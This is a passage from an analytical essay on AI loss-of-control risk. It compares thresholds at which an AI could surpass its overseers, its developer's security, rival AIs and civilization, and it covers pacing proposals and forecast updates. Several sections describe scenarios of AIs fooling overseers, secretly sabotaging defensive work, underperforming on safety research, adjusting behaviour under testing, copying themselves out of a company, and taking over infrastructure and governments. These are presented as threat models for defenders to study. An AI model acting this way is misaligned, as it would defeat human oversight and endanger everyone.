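The *Loss of Control Playbook*, which Stix and colleagues published in November 2025, avoids capability thresholds. They think policymakers can't yet act on capabilities and propensities because researchers don't understand well enough how these lead to loss of control. Definitions of loss of control also differ on how capable the AI must be. Some writers expect it once AI is smarter than people, others associate it with superintelligence, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

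Their alternative is to limit where a system works, what it can reach and what it may do. Suppose a power company wants an AI to schedule maintenance. It would first classify the setting as high-stakes and work out how a failure could spread to connected systems. Next, it would list the connections the AI needs and the harm each could enable. The AI might need sensor readings but no link to the switches. Finally, the company would grant the fewest permissions that let the AI do its job.

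This strengthens the overseers and the security around the system. It is also practical because an inspector can check a list of permissions today but can't easily check a model for hidden abilities.

Stix and colleagues expect the limits to come under pressure, however. Businesses and governments will want to give better AI wider access and use it in more important settings, and an advanced AI might manipulate poorly informed people into granting more access. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and ability that misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could trigger loss of control. People would then have to prevent loss of control indefinitely, with the help of testing, monitoring and emergency plans.

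Capabilities still matter because a system that is good enough at hacking can break through such limits, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

### Buying time for defenders

Slowing AI progress would give every defender more time. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for slowing it enough that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a possible law that would require a developer that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

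Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the delay as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during the delay. The delay mainly benefits the overseers. Amodei, quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, writes that even a short delay gives human researchers more time to study a model before it contributes to its successor.

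The wait would do less for civilization as a whole. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested it in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because developers continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped pacing might gain "an extra year or two".

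A 126-day delay could still postpone the point at which the AI passes civilization by more than 126 days, because the defenders would keep improving in the meantime. In the earlier example, where AI growth doubles and civilization's defenses grow by 7 points a quarter, the AI passes civilization in quarter 10.8. If it reached every level 126 days later, it would pass civilization in quarter 12.9, more than six months later than before. If the defenses weren't growing, the delay would be only 126 days.

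Olle Häggström, who thinks companies should stop rather than slow down, finds Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks, even if all other research stopped during them.

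Amodei's other proposals and Anthropic's voluntary steps help different defenders.

| Measure | Who it mainly strengthens |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies | Overseers, since outsiders could notice what staff miss |
| A delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model | The developer's security, since Anthropic wants time to protect its weights better |
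| No general release of new frontier Claude models until misuse filters improve | Civilization, since fewer attackers would have the models |
| Mandatory tests, with power to block training or release | Civilization, since governments could stop a dangerous model early |
| Blocking more capable models that lack matching gains in safety and security | Overseers and the developer's security, since they would have to keep pace |

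Amodei may extend the training delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The delay is partly a relative threshold because its end date depends on the state of the defenses.

The effect on rivals depends on who has to wait. If only the leading company has to, its rivals catch up and become a better check on its AI, but a less careful company may take the lead. If the law made every American developer wait, the gaps between them might change little, but China could catch up. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so a four-month delay could use up much of that lead.

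On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable AI becomes, rather than only how fast it improves. Reece quotes their call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which would apply even if the AI were perfectly aligned. The limits could change as confidence in safety methods and human capabilities grow. Because the threshold is explicitly relative, it could be much higher if set for people with AI they can trust than for people working alone.

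## What optimists and pessimists each compare with

Altman and Brockman stated their comparison unusually clearly. Most people who write about AI risk leave readers to work it out, and many change comparisons within an argument. Christiano, for example, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a high risk that AI would take over within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them, Donald Trump included, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. That definition compares AI with everybody, but his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky was partly about what overseers can check, and a week after the lectures he was talking mostly about the security of AI companies.

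| Writer | Main comparison | The writer's words, or close to them | Other comparisons the writer uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Overseers | People "cannot mentally check all the possibilities it examines" | A fixed task, such as building a nanosystem; groups of AIs that cooperate |
| Kokotajlo | Rival AIs | A six-month lead would probably be too big to overcome | Civilization, as when France has to fight an army of robots |
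| Carlsmith | Rival AIs | Other AIs will probably be what stops any single AI | In 2021, people at a fixed date: power "in today's world" |
| Christiano | Civilization | Resisting would be like "trying to stop the US military" | Overseers in 2022; developers' security in 2026 |
| Buterin | Civilization | Objects that everyone else's capabilities "stay in roughly the same place" | Rival AIs, since he expects the second-strongest to build defenses |
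| Kapoor and Narayanan, with Bommasani | Civilization | Resilience is the most neglected defense | None in the arguments covered here |

A writer's choice of comparison determines what that writer still has to prove. Yudkowsky has to show that an AI that can fool its reviewers can also defeat everyone else, and Buterin has to show that the defenders will have AI they can trust. The choice doesn't settle whether the writer is an optimist, though. Christiano uses the widest comparison, and he still told his audience that a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

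### Where the disagreement is partly verbal

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree about more than their reputations suggest. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over its future (item 11 in his list of agreements). He also accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try.

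In his disagreement 1, Christiano says he thinks Yudkowsky often slides from the claim that the critical try has to succeed to the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano rejects the second claim because researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for understanding a model's internal workings that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. He worries that nothing forces a company to make progress on these problems, because it can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. He therefore thinks the critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

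Yudkowsky thinks weaker systems can teach people something, but he expects many problems to appear late. He roughly estimates that if deceiving the programmers is a typical alignment problem in how early it appears, around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after deception does. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all of them, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still worked on a much more capable system.

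So both men accept that there is a critical try and that people can learn something before it. They disagree about how much people can learn, and experiments can at least partly answer that question.

### First try or last try

Some critics think the phrase "first try" is confused. They argue that it can't mean the first general AI, because current systems are already fairly general and are far too weak to disempower humanity. It might mean that nobody can reverse the decision to use AI widely, but the same is true of electricity and the internet, so irreversibility alone doesn't show what to do. If it means the system that people build just before AI defeats them, "last try" would be a better name. Earlier AIs would also have done much of the work on that system, so it might not really be humanity's try.

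This is a good objection to a definition based on humanity's defeat. It has less force if a try counts as critical whenever its failure could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe, even if the try succeeds. Suppose the seventh system in a series is the first that could cause such a catastrophe. It is the last try only if it fails. If it is aligned, nothing terrible happens, and the eighth system may be a second critical try.

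The word "first" can make the problem sound too easy, since succeeding once isn't enough. If every critical system has an independent 95% chance of being safe, the chance that ten in a row are safe is about 60%. This assumes that the later systems are still critical, but if the defenders use the seventh system well, they might raise the threshold enough that the eighth is no longer critical.

It is also hard to say when a defeat happens. A country could make misaligned AIs essential to its economy one year and discover five years later that it can't remove them. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, from a takeover in which AIs are visibly in charge. People might pass the point of no return, and lose their last chance to prevent the defeat, without noticing.

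### Yudkowsky's argument applied to civilization

Yudkowsky's argument about overseers assumes a system much smarter than they are. That assumption doesn't automatically extend to civilization, because a system much smarter than its reviewers may not be much smarter than all the world's defenders, who have AI too.

One way to repair the argument is to add that the system improves too fast for anyone to respond. In the worked example, the AI passes its overseers after five months, and civilization grows by 10 points a quarter. To pass civilization within the next three months, the AI would have to gain 110 points instead of its usual 10. Yudkowsky expects fast gains. He points out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed everything humans knew about Go after a day or so of playing against itself. He also argues that human technology arrived in one fast burst, late in the evolution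 of human intelligence.

These examples show that a fast rise is possible, but not that it is likely. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. An AI can't practice defeating civilization that way, though it could practice many of the skills involved. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky applies the evolutionary analogy poorly and is clearly too confident about sudden jumps.

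The other way to repair the argument is to add that the defenders' AIs will side with the attacker, which Yudkowsky also believes. The argument then doesn't require a sudden jump. In the earlier example where civilization's AI systems join the attacker, the attacker passes civilization in quarter 5 while improving at its ordinary rate.

Either premise would be enough to support Yudkowsky's conclusion, and he argues for both, so he may well be right. But neither follows from the overseers' failure. Without either premise, we can conclude only that approval from much less capable overseers is poor evidence that a system is safe. That is a strong reason not to give such a system much power, but it doesn't establish that a single mistake would kill everyone.

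Yudkowsky proposes that humanity back off and make people more intelligent before going any further. This would strengthen every comparison class that includes people, so in practice he too treats the threshold as something people can raise.

### Buterin's argument without a trustworthy AI

Buterin's case for civilization's defenses relies on the second-strongest AI working for people. If every leading AI were misaligned, some of his defenses would weaken much more than others.

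By his estimates, cleaner air, early notice of infection and stronger immune systems would together cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 18. If misaligned AIs run the detection network and quietly disable it, the other two measures would cut the spread only by a factor of 6. If each patient would otherwise infect 18 people, each would then infect three, and the epidemic would grow. The air filters would still work, because a filter that engineers have tested and installed doesn't depend on any AI's goals.

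Secure software is an intermediate case. A small, ordinary program can check a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, even if a misaligned AI wrote both the code and the proof. But people would still have to write a correct specification. The personal AI analyzers that Buterin wants would do worst, because each would have to be loyal to its owner and nearly as capable as the AI trying to persuade that owner.

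*AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the week's news that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, a small hint that AIs may not put full effort into this kind of work. Poor results can have several causes, and a model that holds back is much more worrying than one that lacks a skill. Whatever the cause, a company couldn't assume that a generally capable model would be equally capable at safety work.

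Buterin's claim that the defenders would probably prevent a clean victory is much weaker in this world. He could still claim that the leading AI's power to kill everyone depends on what people build beforehand, but people would have to build most of it before the leading AIs became misaligned, or use designs they could test themselves. They might still persuade one misaligned AI to expose another.

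### A reassuring review of one company

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low, although it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. This reassuring finding covers only one company, so it doesn't show that AI in general is not yet dangerous.

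That conclusion would go far beyond the evidence. METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research, for the models Anthropic had on a single day. METR's judgment did not cover OpenAI, so it does not conflict with the fact that OpenAI's agents had been inside Hugging Face's servers earlier that week.

How far such a finding applies elsewhere depends on why the risk is low. If a model is too weak to overcome the world's defenses, an equally weak model at another company is probably safe in that respect too. If the risk is low because of good security, the finding does not apply to the same model at a company with lax security. METR's earlier conclusion about rogue deployments at four companies has the same limit, because it depended partly on how well each company could respond.

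Even if every company received the same verdict, the risks would add up. If "low" means a 2% chance of catastrophe at each of five companies, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly 10%. Reviewing the companies separately would also miss the possibility of their AIs acting together. The finding about Anthropic could still stand, but a claim about the world would require a review of the other developers, their rivals and the defenses outside all of them.

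### Far apart or in quick succession

Switching between these comparisons matters much less if an AI that passes one threshold soon passes the rest. The deeper dispute between optimists and pessimists is over how long that would take. If an AI can fool its overseers years before it can defeat civilization, people who discover the first problem have time to prevent the second. If the gap is only weeks, Yudkowsky's argument about overseers applies almost as well to civilization as a whole, and most of Buterin's defenses will come too late.

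The thresholds have been widely separated so far. By the summer of 2026, AI agents could get past OpenAI's everyday security but couldn't withstand a serious effort to shut them down. No leading product was more than a few months ahead of its rivals, and nothing suggested that any AI was close to defeating civilization.

Christiano now thinks the later thresholds could follow each other quickly. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes the scenario he described in an interview. A group of agents gains effective control of the company that built it and copies itself out. Billions of highly capable copies take control of infrastructure that depends on the internet, then overthrow the US government. Christiano thought all of this might plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months, but stressed that the timing is very uncertain.

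The thresholds could be close together because passing one can weaken the next opponent. If overseers wrongly approve a system's work, the company's leaders may trust the system with more computing power, wider access to the company's network and some of the defense against other AIs. The extra computing power could widen the system's lead over rival AIs, and the defensive work would let it leave holes in those defenses to exploit later.

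To see the size of this effect in the worked example, suppose the company acts on its misplaced trust as soon as the AI surpasses its overseers. Wider access lowers the company's security by 15 points. More computing power doubles the AI's growth to 20 points a quarter, while its rivals continue at their old pace. The AI also takes on half of civilization's defensive work but secretly achieves nothing, so the defenses grow by 5 points a quarter instead of 10.

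| Comparison class | Passed at, if the thresholds are independent | Passed at, if misplaced trust helps the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers | t ≈ 1.7 | t ≈ 1.7 |
| Developer security | t = 4 | t ≈ 1.7 |
| Rival AIs acting together | never | t ≈ 2.7 |
| Civilization, growing by 10 at first | never | t ≈ 8.3 |

The AI now passes civilization in about two years, whereas otherwise it would never have caught up. Computing power makes the largest difference. If the company withholds it but makes the other two mistakes, the AI never passes its rivals and doesn't pass civilization until quarter 21.7. If the company supplies the computing power but keeps the AI away from defensive work, the AI passes civilization in quarter 11.7. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why someone who estimates each threshold separately could be far too optimistic about the last one.

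### What could interrupt the sequence

A company can refuse to treat an AI's good behavior as a reason to trust it, but this is difficult because good behavior is most of the evidence the company has. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano's warning that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and reports his view that they already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator wants. A company could respond by adopting the limits on access and permissions that Stix and colleagues recommend, and keeping them however well the AI has behaved.

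Even a trusted AI doesn't need unlimited access. The company could require a person to approve any large increase in computing power and have outsiders check how the AI uses it. It could also give defensive work to a different developer's model, which would help unless both models had the same fault. But if the AI is the company's best researcher, a company that withholds computing power from it will fall behind one that doesn't. That pressure is one reason to expect companies to make the mistakes in the example.

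Better security would stop the sequence before an AI could copy itself out, but it may take too long. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thinks fixing this will take months at least, and possibly 6 to 12, which is as long as the whole scenario Häggström describes. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now, though he admits that few people agree.

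Weak security also affects the comparison with rivals, because a rival that steals the leader's methods can catch up. This makes it less likely that a single AI will pull far ahead. But Christiano fears that thieves would keep racing while the original developer slowed down for safety. A stolen model would restrain the leader's AI only if the thief could align it, and someone who stole a model to win a race seems unlikely to take the time to do that.

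Governments could still act after an AI had pulled ahead of its rivals. In 2022 Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, and how strongly governments would respond. He was less reassuring about the response in his 2026 lectures, where he said that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI was causing the trouble or whether a government or technology company was abusing AI. Civilization could then be able to stop the AI but unable to agree to do so. Governments could reduce this risk by deciding in advance who has the authority to order a shutdown and what evidence would justify one.

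### Why the expected speed now matters so much

All these interruptions take time, so how well they work depends on how fast AI improves. In November 2026 several prominent forecasters concluded that it was improving much faster than they had thought.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, made the most detailed change. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly.

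Then METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

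METR had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical one. This put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

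They now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

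They reached the 2027 date by several routes.

| Method | When it predicts a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, adjusted to fit a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| A simple extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

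The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data behind it comes from one company. Lifland and colleagues warn that staff estimates may be too high and that their own work, which they published quickly, may contain errors. Their full model also predicts a later date when they add an estimate of how small the speed-up was in May. Their most important single source was the METR assessment, and METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. According to Constantin, Christiano also relied partly on METR's findings, along with the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month, so his forecast is not fully independent of theirs.

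Others have changed their views less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. The two agreed that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan, though Patel had expected a debate.

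None of these forecasts gives the date of a danger threshold, since outperforming AI researchers isn't the same as defeating defenders. They matter because they suggest how little time there might be between thresholds. Faster AI research doesn't by itself make air filters or software fixes arrive sooner. If AI progresses at twice its old pace and a company needs a year to fix its security, it will face an AI that has made two years of progress at the old rate.

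Christiano's change of tone shows how much depends on timing. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at closer to 10% than 1%, and gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the timing, this is close to the picture Christiano might have given a decade earlier. Christiano had always thought that weaker AIs could help people prepare for stronger ones, but they can help much less if the stronger ones arrive within months.

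The pace may also become harder to follow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. If the thresholds are close together, an AI could pass the second before anyone has finished testing for the first.
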